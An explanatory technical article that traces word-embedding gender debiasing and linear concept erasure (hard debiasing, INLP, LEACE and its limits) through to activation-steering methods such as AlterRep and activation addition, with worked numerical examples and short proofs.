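# From concept erasure in NLP debiasing to activation steering for AI safety

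## Activations, probes and the first edits of a gender direction

Computer systems that process text turn words into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and compute with those vectors. Since 2016, researchers have also edited the vectors directly. In natural language processing (NLP), they usually wanted to remove information. For example, a system that ranks job applicants should not base its ranking on gender, so researchers looked for the part of each vector that encoded gender and deleted it. From 2023 on, AI safety researchers added vectors to the internal state of a running language model to make its output more honest, for example, or less toxic. The arithmetic is much the same in both cases, and in both it is a good deal harder to show that an edit had the intended effect, and no others that matter, than to make the edit.

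### Vectors for words and vectors inside a model

A word embedding is a table that gives each word one vector. An algorithm such as word2vec fills in the table using only the pattern of which words occur near which others in a large body of text. The early work on gender centred on an embedding trained on Google News articles, which has 300 numbers for each of 3 million words and phrases. Words with similar meanings have vectors that are close together, and differences between vectors track relations between words. The vector for *man* minus the vector for *woman* is close to *king* minus *queen*, so subtraction and addition can answer "man is to king as woman is to what?". *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) showed that the same arithmetic also reproduces gender stereotypes, such as the one in its title.

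A word in such a table has the same vector in every sentence. Modern language models are transformers, networks that consist of a stack of layers, and they compute a fresh vector for each token (a word or a piece of one) at every layer. These vectors are the model's activations, and they depend on context, so *bank* gets one vector beside a river and another beside a cashier. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on each token separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. If x is the vector for one token at the start of a layer, then, as *From Directions to Cones* (2025) sets it out, the layer computes

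x′ = x + Attention(x and the vectors of the earlier tokens)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

and passes x″ on to the next layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth it is simply the sum of the token's starting embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model converts it into scores for the possible next tokens.

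This design makes the residual stream a convenient place to make an edit, because whatever is added to it stays there for all later layers unless one of them cancels it. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, without changing the model's behavior. Since no single coordinate is special, researchers look for a gender direction rather than one coordinate that encodes gender.

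### Scores and projections

A direction is a vector g of length 1. The dot product of a vector w with g, written w·g, is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It measures how far w extends along g, and is positive if w points toward g's side, negative if it points toward the opposite side, and zero if the two are perpendicular. If w also has length 1, the dot product equals the cosine of the angle between them. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) applies this inside a transformer by projecting the residual stream at a token onto a "sentiment direction", which gives a number for the sentiment of the text at that token. Several ways of finding this direction gave nearly the same one.

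Orthogonal projection sets the score to zero. Suppose, in a made-up two-dimensional example, that g = (0.6, 0.8) and the vector for *nurse* is (1, 0). The score is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. The part of *nurse* that lies along g is 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48), and subtracting it leaves (0.64, −0.48). The new score is 0.384 − 0.384 = 0. The vector now has length 0.8, so dividing it by 0.8 restores its length to 1 and gives (0.8, −0.6). The general formula, before rescaling, is w − (w·g)g, which gives the closest vector to w that has a zero score. The subtraction leaves only one direction in which words can differ in this example, but it leaves 299 in a 300-dimensional space, and it doesn't change the vectors' components in those directions.

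*The Concept Allocation Zone* (2026) describes a simple way to find a direction, called the difference in means, which subtracts the average activation of examples that lack the concept from the average of those that have it, then scales the result to length 1. Editing along that direction relies on a further assumption, which *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) states for a feature with two values: projections onto the direction separate the examples by value, and moving a projection to where the other group sits changes the model's output just as changing the input would. A direction that separates the examples does not necessarily have this effect on the output. Directions can also overlap. Karayalçin (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, notes that a large model may learn more feature directions than its space has dimensions. In that case they cannot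 all be perpendicular, and removing one will also remove a little of some others.

### What a linear probe measures

A linear probe is a small classifier that learns a direction from labelled examples. For an attribute with two values, it computes h·w + b from an activation h, where w and b are learned, and predicts one value if the result is above zero and the other if it is below. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers because they measure a network at many places without changing it. They trained probes to predict what a picture showed from activations at successive depths of ResNet-50, an image classifier. The probes' error fell at almost every step, from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest point.

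The same paper also shows that a probe can do well on an untrained network. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the probe's error fell from 8% to 2% before any training, because random layers happen to rearrange the input usefully. A probe's score therefore has to be compared with a baseline. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews this problem and a deeper one. The probe and the model learn separately, so a successful probe shows that the activations correlate with the attribute, but not that the model uses it. In an experiment that Belinkov cites, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy built training sets in which a linguistic property never varied and so could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the resulting models. To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers have to intervene in it.

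### Hard debiasing, step by step

Bolukbasi and colleagues edited word embeddings with a method known as hard debiasing, which later work took as its starting point. They credit Schmidt, who in 2015 had already independently proposed removing one dimension for each gendered word pair.

Bolukbasi and colleagues began with ten word pairs: *she–he*, *her–his*, *woman–man*, *Mary–John*, *herself–himself*, *daughter–son*, *mother–father*, *gal–guy*, *girl–boy* and *female–male*. Subtracting one word's vector from the other's in each pair gives ten difference vectors. These don't all point the same way, partly because words have several senses (*man* is also an exclamation and a verb) and partly because word counts are noisy. The researchers therefore took the top principal component of the ten vectors, the direction that accounts for the most variation among them, and called it the gender direction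 g. It accounted for most of the variation, whereas no direction stands out like that among ten random vectors.

Bolukbasi and colleagues next had to decide which words should be neutral. They used dictionary definitions to pick out 218 gender-specific words from a vocabulary of 26,377. They then trained a linear classifier, in effect a probe, on these labels and applied it to the full 3 million entries, which added several thousand more gender-specific words. They treated everything outside the final list of 6,449 as neutral. The division was rough, since the classifier's F-score, which falls with both misses and false alarms from a maximum of 1, was about 0.63 in cross-validation. They acknowledge that the choice of words is subjective and should depend on the application.

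The first edit, "neutralize", applies the projection from the *nurse* example to every neutral word, removing its component along g and rescaling its vector to length 1. The second, "equalize", adjusts gendered pairs such as *grandmother* and *grandfather*. It averages the two vectors and removes the average's component along g, which leaves a shared vector m. It then places the two words at m + cg and m − cg, choosing c so that both have length 1. After both edits, the score w·g is zero for any neutral word w, so its dot product with either member of the pair is w·m. *Babysit*, which was closer to *grandmother*, is now equally close to both.

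Equalizing can erase useful distinctions between words, such as the fact that English speakers use "grandfather" as a verb, as in grandfathering a regulation, but don't use "grandmother" that way. Bolukbasi and colleagues also offered a softer version that balances removing bias against preserving the original distances between words, but it removed less of the bias.

### Bias as a projection

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) defines the gender bias of a word w as its projection w·(he − she), with every word vector scaled to length 1. A large positive value means that the word leans male, and a large negative value means that it leans female. For a whole embedding, Bolukbasi and colleagues used a similar measure, the average absolute cosine between the gender direction g and a list of words that should be neutral. For 327 occupations, this average was 0.08.

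The definition loosely matches stereotypes that people recognise. Occupations' projections onto the *she–he* direction correlated at 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped those occupations were. The projections also correlated at 0.81 between two embeddings that came from different texts and different algorithms.

Using the same number to judge the edit is a problem because neutralizing sets w·g to zero for every neutral word, so the average over neutral words has to be zero afterwards. Bolukbasi and colleagues also prove that bias with respect to the equalized pairs vanishes, and the proof takes a few lines because the result is true by construction. A perfect score confirms that the subtraction worked, but it does not measure whether gender can still be predicted from the other 299 dimensions. Gonen and Goldberg's central complaint about debiasing methods was that they directly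 target the definition of bias that is then used to evaluate them.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested their method with human judges. They had the embedding generate 150 analogies for *she–he* and asked ten crowd workers about each one. At least half the workers judged 19% of the analogies to be stereotyped before debiasing, and 6% afterwards. Scores on standard tests of the embedding's usefulness barely changed (from 62.3 to 62.4 and from 54.5 to 54.1 on two tests of word similarity, and 57.0 both times on analogies). Human judgement is better evidence than their own metric, which the method itself sets to zero, but part of the drop from 19% to 6% also follows from the method's construction. The generator ranks a candidate pair of words by the cosine between their difference and *she* minus *he*. After equalizing, *she* minus *he* lies entirely along g, while the difference between two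 neutral words has no component along g, so the cosine is zero and the generator cannot select the pair.

Only one of the checks by Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for gender outside the gender direction. It concerned what they called indirect bias. For example, *receptionist* is closer to *softball* than to *football*, and they calculated that gender accounts for 67% of its similarity to *softball*. After debiasing, *infielder* and *major leaguer* moved up among the five occupations nearest the *softball* end of the softball–football axis, while *receptionist* and *waitress* dropped out and *bookkeeper* remained. The paper had no ground truth for how large such effects should be and set no criterion for failure, so this check was only an illustration of what it called a "promising" qualitative improvement.

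### Reading, removing and adding

Papers that built on this work use a direction v and an activation h in three different ways, which are easy to confuse.

- Reading computes the score h·v, usually with a probe, and changes nothing. The claim is that the information is there.
- Removing replaces h with h − (h·v)v, so that every example has the same score of zero. The claim is that the information has gone, or at least that a certain kind of classifier can no longer find it.
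- Adding replaces h with h + cv, where the number c sets the strength. The claim is about behaviour: the model's output changes in the intended way.

Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for another. A probe may accurately predict an attribute from a direction that the model doesn't use, in which case adding more of that direction may do nothing useful. A steering vector may change a model's tone even if no one has shown that it represents the concept it is named after.

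The main steps from the first of these edits to the steering methods of 2023 were these:

- In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues published hard debiasing.
- In 2019 Gonen and Goldberg showed that classifiers could still recover much of the gender information from debiased embeddings.
- In *Null It Out* (2020), Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues replaced hand-picked directions with ones that probes find and remove in a loop, a method they named iterative nullspace projection (INLP).
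- In 2021 a journal published *Amnesic Probing*, by Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), which used erasure as a causal test: take a property out and see whether the model's predictions suffer.
- *LEACE* (2023) gave a formula for the smallest edit that provably stops every linear classifier from detecting a concept.
- In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues introduced activation addition, which takes the difference between a model's activations on two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and adds it to the residual stream as the model runs.
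- In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou, Phan and colleagues brought reading and control together under one name, applied them to safety topics such as honesty and power-seeking, and cited gender bias in word embeddings, linear probes and concept erasure among the earlier work.

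## What is proved about removing an attribute

Subtracting a vector's component along one gender direction sets its score along that direction to zero, but some other combination of its coordinates may still predict gender. From 2020 on, researchers aimed for a stronger property called linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier can predict the attribute better than a constant guess. Several edits have been proved to give vectors this property. The proofs are short and make it fairly easy to see what information an edit can leave in the vectors.

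### Iterative nullspace projection

Hard debiasing relied on word pairs that people had picked. INLP, the method of Ravfogel and colleagues, finds its directions by training classifiers:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the attribute from the vectors.
2. Find the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors that its weights map to zero. For an attribute with two values, the classifier has a single direction w, and its nullspace contains every vector perpendicular to w.
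3. Project all the vectors orthogonally onto the nullspace. The classifier now gives every vector the same output, so it is useless.
4. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors and repeat. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common value, a level known as majority accuracy.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that each classifier's direction is perpendicular to those from earlier rounds, so no round undoes another and a single projection matrix can replace the separate projections.

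A made-up two-dimensional dataset shows why one round is usually not enough. Its two classes are equally common and have means (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Over the whole dataset, each coordinate has variance 2 and the covariance between them is 1, so the covariance matrix is Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]].

On average the classes differ only in the first coordinate, but a good classifier also uses the second. The two coordinates are positively correlated within each class, so subtracting half of the second from the first cancels some of the noise. A least-squares classifier therefore has the direction (2, −1), and it accounts for two-thirds of the variance in the labels. Removing the component along this direction moves the class means to (0.2, 0.4) and (−0.2, −0.4). Because the means still differ, a new classifier can account for about 7% of the variance. A second round removes this remaining difference,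 but it also reduces every vector to zero, because the data had only two dimensions.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) argues that the classifiers Ravfogel and colleagues mainly used have a similar problem. These were support vector machines, which find the direction with the widest gap between the classes. The points near the edges of the classes determine that direction, and the many interior points have little or no influence on it. If a plane separated the classes perfectly before the projection, no plane will afterwards, but the best classifier may still make only one mistake.

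Each round also removes dimensions. If the vectors span r dimensions and the attribute has two values, at least r − n dimensions remain after n rounds. Each round removes more dimensions when the attribute has more values. *LEACE* reports using INLP to try to remove 18 part-of-speech tags, such as noun and verb, from the 768-dimensional activations of the language model BERT. Twenty rounds removed 360 dimensions, nearly half of the total, and a classifier could still predict the tags more accurately than by always guessing the most common one.

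INLP can take more rounds than the number of directions that need to be removed. In the two-dimensional example it needs two rounds, but removing the direction (1, 0) alone would have made the class means equal, which is all that linear guardedness requires. The number of rounds therefore doesn't support Ravfogel and colleagues' conclusion that dozens to hundreds of directions in the embedding carry gender.

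### Removing the difference between class means

Haghighatkhah and colleagues introduced mean projection, which removes each vector's component along the difference between the two class means, so that the means coincide. An attribute with n values needs n − 1 such projections.

Spectral attribute removal (SAL), by Shao, Ziser and Cohen, computes the covariance between every coordinate of the vectors and every label, then projects out the directions along which this covariance is largest. *LEACE* shows that SAL is equivalent to mean projection when the attribute has two values. In general, SAL achieves linear guardedness if it removes every direction with nonzero covariance.

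RLACE, from Ravfogel and other collaborators, treats erasure as a game between two players. One chooses a projection that removes a fixed number of dimensions, and the other trains the best linear classifier it can on what is left. The first player tries to maximise that classifier's loss. Some versions of the game can be solved with a formula, but most need gradient-based optimisation.

### Why equal means are enough

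The central theorem in *LEACE* concerns loss functions, which measure how far a prediction is from the right label. It covers every convex loss, meaning that the loss of an average prediction is never more than the average of the losses. The usual training losses, such as squared error and cross-entropy, are convex. For vectors x and labels z, the following statements are equivalent:

- No linear predictor of z from x has a lower expected loss than the best constant prediction, under any convex loss. This is the paper's definition of linear guardedness.
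- Every class has the same mean vector.
- Every coordinate of x has zero covariance with every label.
- Every linear function of x has the same average in every class.

To see why equal means imply guardedness, take any linear predictor f and replace each vector by the mean of its class. Because f is linear, its output at the class mean is the average of its outputs within the class. Jensen's inequality says that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function, so the replacement cannot increase the expected loss. But if all the class means are equal, the replacement turns every vector into the same vector μ, and f then gives the same prediction for every example. In symbols:

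E[loss(f(x), z)] ≥ E[loss(f(class mean), z)] = E[loss(f(μ), z)] ≥ loss of the best constant prediction

So f could not have beaten a constant to begin with.

For the converse, suppose that no linear predictor beats a constant under cross-entropy, the loss used in logistic regression. The best constant prediction gives each class j its overall frequency pⱼ. Since no linear predictor does better, the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights is zero at this prediction. For class j, that derivative is the average of (pⱼ − zⱼ)x, where zⱼ is 1 for members of the class and 0 otherwise. This is the covariance of x with zⱼ, with the sign reversed. The covariance equals pⱼ times the difference between the class mean and the overall mean. Since it is zero for every class, all the class means are equal.

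This result lets anybody check a statement about infinitely many possible classifiers by computing a few averages. It also supplied the proof that mean projection and SAL had lacked.

### The smallest edit

Many edits make the class means equal, including the one that sets every vector to zero. Among edits that replace each vector x with Px + b, where P is a matrix and b a fixed vector, LEACE is the one that makes the class means equal while changing the vectors least. Let S be the matrix of covariances between x and the labels. Such an edit achieves linear guardedness if and only if PS = 0. For two classes, P must send the difference between the class means to zero. For k classes, the deviations of the class means from the overall mean span at most k − 1 dimensions, so in the part-of-speech experiment LEACE had to remove only 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360.

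Among all the edits that satisfy PS = 0, the one with the smallest mean squared change is

r(x) = x − W⁻¹QW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall mean, W = Σ^(−1/2) is the whitening matrix, and Q is the orthogonal projection onto the space that the columns of WS span. (If Σ has no inverse, pseudoinverses replace the inverses.) Whitening transforms the data so that it has variance 1 in every direction. The edit finds the part of the whitened vector that correlates with the labels, converts that part back to the original coordinates, and subtracts it from x.

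Whitening matters because the coordinates of real data are correlated. An edit that deletes one coordinate can therefore partly rebuild it from the others, as long as it uses only information that is uncorrelated with the label. The best reconstruction is easy to work out in whitened coordinates because the components are uncorrelated with each other. It keeps the components that are uncorrelated with the label and drops the rest.

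In the two-dimensional example, μ is zero and the difference between the class means points along d = (1, 0). With two classes the formula reduces to

P = I − d dᵀΣ⁻¹ / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The inverse of Σ is ⅓ × [[2, −1], [−1, 2]]. So dᵀΣ⁻¹ is (2/3, −1/3), dᵀΣ⁻¹d is 2/3, and dividing the one by the other gives (1, −1/2). Therefore

P = [[1, 0], [0, 1]] − [[1, −1/2], [0, 0]] = [[0, 1/2], [0, 1]]

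This matrix keeps the second coordinate and replaces the first with half of the second, so (3, 2) becomes (1, 2). Mean projection, which is orthogonal, sets the first coordinate to zero and gives (0, 2).

The longer calculation, which uses whitening, gives the same answer. Whitening turns (3, 2) into about (1.94, 0.94) and d into about (0.79, −0.21). The projection of the whitened vector onto the whitened d is 2 times the whitened d. Undoing the whitening turns this projection into (2, 0), and subtracting that from (3, 2) leaves (1, 2).

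Both edits achieve linear guardedness here, since the second coordinate x₂ has mean zero in both classes and so does any multiple of it. Orthogonal projection sets the first coordinate x₁ to zero, which gives a mean squared change of 2. Replacing x₁ with ax₂ gives a mean squared change of 2 − 2a + 2a². This is smallest at a = 1/2, the LEACE edit, where it equals 1.5. LEACE makes the smaller change on average, but not for every vector. For example, it moves (0, 2) to (1, 2), while orthogonal projection leaves (0, 2) unchanged.

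An orthogonal projection moves each vector to the nearest point in a given subspace, but linear guardedness does not fix the subspace. It fixes only the direction that the edit must collapse, here the horizontal one. Orthogonal projection moves the vectors onto the vertical axis. LEACE uses an oblique projection, which moves them horizontally onto the line through (1, 2), and this line is closer to most of the data. The same line is the nullspace of the least-squares classifier, so the first round of INLP also projects onto it. But INLP moves the vectors at right angles to the line, which does not make the class means equal.

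How much smaller a change the oblique projection makes than the orthogonal one depends on the correlations between coordinates. If the coordinates in the example were uncorrelated, the LEACE edit would be the orthogonal projection. *LEACE* gives a more favourable case, in which the first coordinate is unrelated to the label and the second is the sum of the first coordinate and the label. Replacing the second coordinate with a copy of the first erases the label as well as deleting it does, but with a mean squared change of 1 instead of 2.

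The theorem also shows that the same edit minimises the mean squared change under every norm that comes from an inner product, including every way of weighting the coordinates. However, an oblique projection can lengthen vectors. In the example, it sends (0, 2), which has length 2, to (1, 2), which has length about 2.24. In the LEACE paper's experiments with concept scrubbing, which edits every layer of a language model, some models' activations grew until the computation failed. The paper's fix was to mix in some of the orthogonal projection wherever the edit would have increased the total variance. The mixture keeps the guarantee because any weighted average of two matrices with PS = 0 also satisfies PS = 0.

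The edit can be even smaller if each vector's label is known when the edit is made. One then shifts each class so that its mean equals the overall mean. In the example, this subtracts (1, 0) from vectors in the first class and adds it to those in the second, for a mean squared change of 1. Ordinary LEACE needs labels only to compute P and b, and can then edit unlabelled vectors.

### What linear guardedness does not cover

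Accuracy is not a convex loss, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a classifier's accuracy falls to the majority-class rate. Suppose one class consists of −1, −1 and 2, and the other of 1, 1 and −2. Both means are zero, so the best linear predictor under any convex loss is a constant. Yet assigning negative numbers to the first class and positive numbers to the second classifies four of the six correctly. Ravfogel and colleagues had defined guardedness by accuracy, and under their definition these six numbers are not guarded.

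Haghighatkhah and colleagues also count misclassifications, which explains why they warn that a few outliers can ruin mean projection even though it always satisfies the LEACE definition. They proved a result about accuracy for a different method, which replaces each class mean with a Tukey median, a central point chosen so that any plane through it leaves as many data points as possible on both sides. After projection along the difference between the two medians, even the best linear classifier must make a minimum number of mistakes, but for two classes of 7,500 words each in 300 dimensions, that minimum is only 25 in 15,000. They also show that for some datasets no single projection can do better by more than a constant factor, so very little is guaranteed about accuracy in the worst case.

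I would not make too much of this for ordinary probes.

Researchers train linear probes by minimising a convex loss. A probe that reaches the minimum on guarded data gives every example the same score, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out for logistic regression. The paper also notes that the class means are equal only in the data used to compute the edit. In new data they will differ slightly, and the squared difference grows with the ratio of dimensions to examples. A probe on held-out data can therefore beat chance even though the theorem is correct.

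A more serious limit is that classes with equal means can differ in other ways. If one class consists of the numbers 2 and −2 and the other only of zeros, no linear predictor does better than a constant under a convex loss, but squaring the numbers separates the classes perfectly. After INLP, a small neural network could still recover gender from word embeddings. In the special case where the classes' distributions have the same shape and differ only in where they are centred, making the means equal makes the distributions identical, so no classifier can tell the classes apart.

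What comes after the edit therefore matters. Ravfogel and colleagues placed their projection just before the last layer of a trained classifier and retrained only that layer. Since that layer is linear, the guarantee applies to its scores. But *LEACE* notes that if a multiclass classifier converts its scores into probabilities, a second classifier can sometimes recover the attribute from those probabilities, because the conversion is nonlinear. An edit in the middle of a transformer has many nonlinear layers after it, any of which could turn a difference in spread back into a difference in means.

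### Guarded overall but not within a group

Linear guardedness is defined by averages over a whole dataset, so it can fail within a subset. Ravfogel and colleagues use the example of biographies labelled with profession and gender. Gender may be guarded over all the biographies, while a linear classifier can still predict it among the nurses. To address this, they trained each round's classifier on biographies from one randomly chosen profession, which pushes the data toward guardedness within every profession.

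He and colleagues prove that a sensitive attribute often cannot be guarded both over the whole dataset and within each class of a task label that recipients of the data may predict. Guarding it in both ways is impossible if the attribute and the label are associated and the edited vectors still contain a linear signal for the task.

Their medical example shows why. A hospital shares vectors computed from chest X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), but wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, since a tube reveals past treatment. In a dataset of 19,237 X-rays, about 88% of the images with a tube show pneumothorax, compared with about 11% of those without. Suppose a linear score averages 1 for images with pneumothorax and 0 for the rest, and carries no further information about tubes. Its average is then 0.88 among images with a tube and 0.11 among those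 without, but guardedness over the whole dataset requires the two averages to be equal. To make them equal while keeping the gap between the diagnoses at 1 in both groups, the score would have to average 0.77 lower for images with a tube than for images with the same diagnosis but no tube. Anyone who knows the diagnosis could then use the score to detect the tube.

So global erasure can make the diagnosis harder to predict in order to hide a difference that can be inferred from the diagnosis anyway, while leaving information about the tube within each diagnosis. Even when task and attribute are unrelated, global erasure may fail within groups. Suppose y and z are independent fair coin flips, coded 0 and 1, and the released vector contains only whether they differ. The vector alone carries no information about z, but z can be computed from the vector and y together.

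SPLINCE, a later variant of LEACE, removes the vectors' covariance with the attribute while keeping their covariance with the task label unchanged, in order to protect the task. He et al. show that this cannot resolve the conflict. Because SPLINCE keeps the task signal, it must leave some covariance with the attribute within at least one task class whenever the attribute and task labels are associated. For an attribute with two values, it also removes the same direction as LEACE, so a linear task classifier retrained to its optimum without regularisation makes the same predictions after either edit.

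The paper's own proposal, task-conditional LEACE, computes the covariance between the vectors and the attribute separately within each of the two task classes and removes the resulting directions, at most two in all. On the data used to compute the edit, the attribute is then linearly guarded within each class. It is no longer guarded overall, because a recipient can still use the diagnosis to guess whether a chest tube is present.

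He and colleagues checked the theory on four image models and 85 pairs of attributes of face photographs. In every model, information about the attribute remained within task classes after LEACE. On the X-rays, tubes were still detectable within each diagnosis, even though an attack that used only the edited vectors did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone. An auditor might have taken that attack's poor result as a sign that the erasure had worked. Whether the conditional target is the right one depends on the purpose. It suits a hospital that has already decided to share diagnoses. Someone who thinks that a gender gap between professions is itself the injustice has reason to want the global version, but will have to accept its drawbacks.

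### Can an edit defeat every classifier?

Full erasure would make the edited vector statistically independent of the attribute, so that no classifier of any kind could predict it. *LEACE* conjectures that this is intractable in general without destroying other information, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. Part of the evidence is that earlier nonlinear methods worked against one family of classifiers but failed against others. The paper also suggests that erasing a concept is probably at least as hard as extracting it, and in the worst case the vectors could contain the attribute in encrypted form. This argument is plausible, but it is not a proof. The encrypted case is also less worrying than it sounds, since an ordinary classifier cannot use an attribute that no feasible computation can decode.

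Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, claim to have proved something much stronger about whether editing a language model's activations can erase harmful concepts and leave its other abilities intact. Their theorem assumes only that the activation vectors have finite variance and are statistically dependent on the concept label. It states that any edit whose output varies but is independent of the label changes the vectors more than replacing them all with their overall mean would. If so, the least damaging way to erase a concept completely would be to replace every vector with the mean, which also erases all other information in them.

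The theorem as stated is false. Let each vector be a pair (z, b), where z is the label and b is an unrelated coin flip, both coded as +1 or −1. Replacing z with 0 and keeping b gives an output that varies but is independent of the label. This changes the vectors by a mean squared distance of 1, while replacing every vector with the mean (0, 0) changes them by 2. One step mistakenly treats an output that is independent of the label as constant within each label. Independence requires only that the output have the same distribution for every label, so it can still vary within each one.

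Yang and colleagues plotted activations in two dimensions and saw a curved boundary between harmless prompts and prompts written to get around a model's safety training. If the boundary is curved in the full space too, linear edits will miss part of the difference. This is a good reason to doubt that linear edits can fully erase harmfulness, but it doesn't show that nonlinear erasure is impossible.

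Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, set out conditions under which removing an attribute would succeed. They assume that each vector x is a function of the attribute c and everything else, u. Different pairs (u, c) must give different vectors, and u must be statistically independent of c. They then train two networks. An encoder turns x into a new vector r, and a decoder tries to rebuild x from r and c. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises statistical dependence between r and c. The idea is that r does not need to contain c, because the decoder already receives it, but must contain everything else.

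Suppose that training succeeds perfectly, so that the decoder rebuilds every x exactly and r is fully independent of c. The theorem says that r then keeps as much information about x as any function of x that is independent of c could. For discrete variables the argument takes three steps. Write H for entropy, the amount of uncertainty in a variable, and H(r | c) for what remains of it once c is known:

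- H(r) = H(r | c), because r is independent of c.
- H(r | c) = H(x | c), because once c is known, x determines r and the decoder recovers x from r.
- H(x | c) = H(u), because once c is known, x and u determine each other, and u is independent of c.

So r contains exactly as much information as u. Any other encoding that is independent of c also satisfies the first step, but because it is a function of x, its entropy given c cannot exceed H(x | c). The pair (z, b) from the counterexample is the simplest case, where c is z, u is b, and the ideal encoder keeps b.

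This theorem depends heavily on its conditions, which Simai and colleagues say training is not guaranteed to meet. They also prove that when reconstruction is imperfect but the error is small, little of u is lost, provided that u depends on x in a stable way. That result does not show how much of c remains in r. The evidence on how much remains comes from statistical tests and from nonlinear classifiers trained on r, and a stronger classifier might find traces of c that these missed.

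The assumption that u is independent of c is also doubtful in the cases people care about. In biographies, profession is part of the "everything else" that the edit should preserve, and it is associated with gender. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that perfect preservation and perfect erasure are then incompatible, though small violations of the assumption did only a little damage in their simulations. The result of He and colleagues also applies here, since it has a version for full independence. If r is independent of gender but still predicts profession, and profession is associated with gender, then r must carry information about gender among people of the same profession.

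None of this refutes the conjecture in *LEACE*, which is about whether anyone can find a full erasure in practice. The theorem of Simai and colleagues describes what a successful one would preserve. LEACE returns a vector in the same space as the original, so the model's later layers can still use it. The encoder's output r is in a new space that those layers weren't trained on. Turning r back into an activation requires giving the decoder a value of the attribute, which puts the attribute back in.

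## Adding a direction and how it relates to removal

A decoder that needs a value of the attribute can be given one other than the true value, so whoever supplies the value can choose it. This is closer to what safety researchers wanted from 2023 on. They wanted models to be honest, and a model that can no longer represent honesty is not obviously more honest. Their methods mostly add a vector, whereas the debiasing methods removed one. Adding and removing a vector have quite different effects on the information in the activations, even though they look like the same operation with the sign changed.

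### From removing a property to reversing it

*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) turned INLP into AlterRep, a method for changing a property's value, and used it to study grammar. In "The skater the officers love ___ happy", the missing verb lies outside the relative clause *the officers love*, so it should agree with *skater*. A model that misidentifies where the clause ends may make the verb agree with *officers* instead. AlterRep edits BERT's activation at the missing verb to encode that this position is inside the clause, and the researchers check whether BERT shifts from *is* toward *are*.

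The method starts with several rounds of INLP (eight in the main experiments), each of which gives a direction wᵢ that separates words inside a relative clause from words outside it. These directions are perpendicular to each other, so an activation h splits into its components along them and a remainder, h₀. INLP would keep only h₀. AlterRep keeps the components as well, but flips the sign of any that point to the wrong side, and multiplies them all by a strength α. If the directions have length 1, the "inside" and "outside" versions of h are

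h⁺ = h₀ + α Σ |h·wᵢ| wᵢ

h⁻ = h₀ − α Σ |h·wᵢ| wᵢ

With a single direction (1, 0) and α = 1, the "inside" version of (−3, 2) is (3, 2), its mirror image across the probe's boundary. With α = 4, the value used in the experiments, it is (12, 2). A vector near the boundary moves very little, because the edit only multiplies the vector's existing component along the direction.

The "inside" edit raised the probability of the wrong verb form by up to 14 percentage points. The "outside" edit lowered it by at most 2 points, but it was only 8% to begin with. In sentences where BERT had originally preferred the wrong form, the "outside" edit lowered that probability by up to 16 points. All the sentences used to find the directions were in the past tense, to keep singular and plural out of the directions, and random directions did not produce the same pattern. Probes could find the clause boundary at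 every layer, but the edits had the predicted effects only in the middle layers, which is direct evidence that a probe can detect a feature using a direction that is useless for changing behaviour.

### Edits found by gradient descent

Other methods came from research on controlling the text a model writes. The Plug and Play Language Model of Dathathri and colleagues (2020) uses a separate classifier for each attribute and perturbs the activations during generation so that the text better fits the classifier's target. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trace the idea of perturbing activations to such methods, and note that these methods are slow because they need repeated forward and backward passes through the network.

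Subramani and colleagues (2022) kept the model's weights fixed and used gradient descent to search for a "steering vector" that makes the model produce a particular sentence. Turner and colleagues say the search succeeded almost perfectly, but that each new vector required its own optimisation.

If a linear probe computes the probability of "true" from the score θ·h, the gradient of that probability with respect to h always points along θ, and only its length depends on h. A gradient step therefore adds a multiple of one fixed vector, which can be computed in advance. The steering methods of 2023 all used precomputed vectors, though most got the vector from a subtraction rather than a probe.

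### Four ways to steer

Activation addition, the method of Turner and colleagues, needs only two prompts:

1. Choose a prompt with the wanted property and one without it, and pad the shorter one so that both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each and record the activations entering layer l. Call these h₊ and h₋.
3. Subtract one from the other, position by position.
4. Run the model on the user's prompt, add c(h₊ − h₋) to the activations entering layer l, starting at a chosen token position, and let the model continue.

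Researchers find the layer l and the coefficient c by trial and error. The coefficient is usually below 15, and the middle layers tend to work best. For example, adding the activation difference between "weddings" and a blank prompt at layer 16 of GPT-2-XL, with c = 1, makes the model write about weddings.

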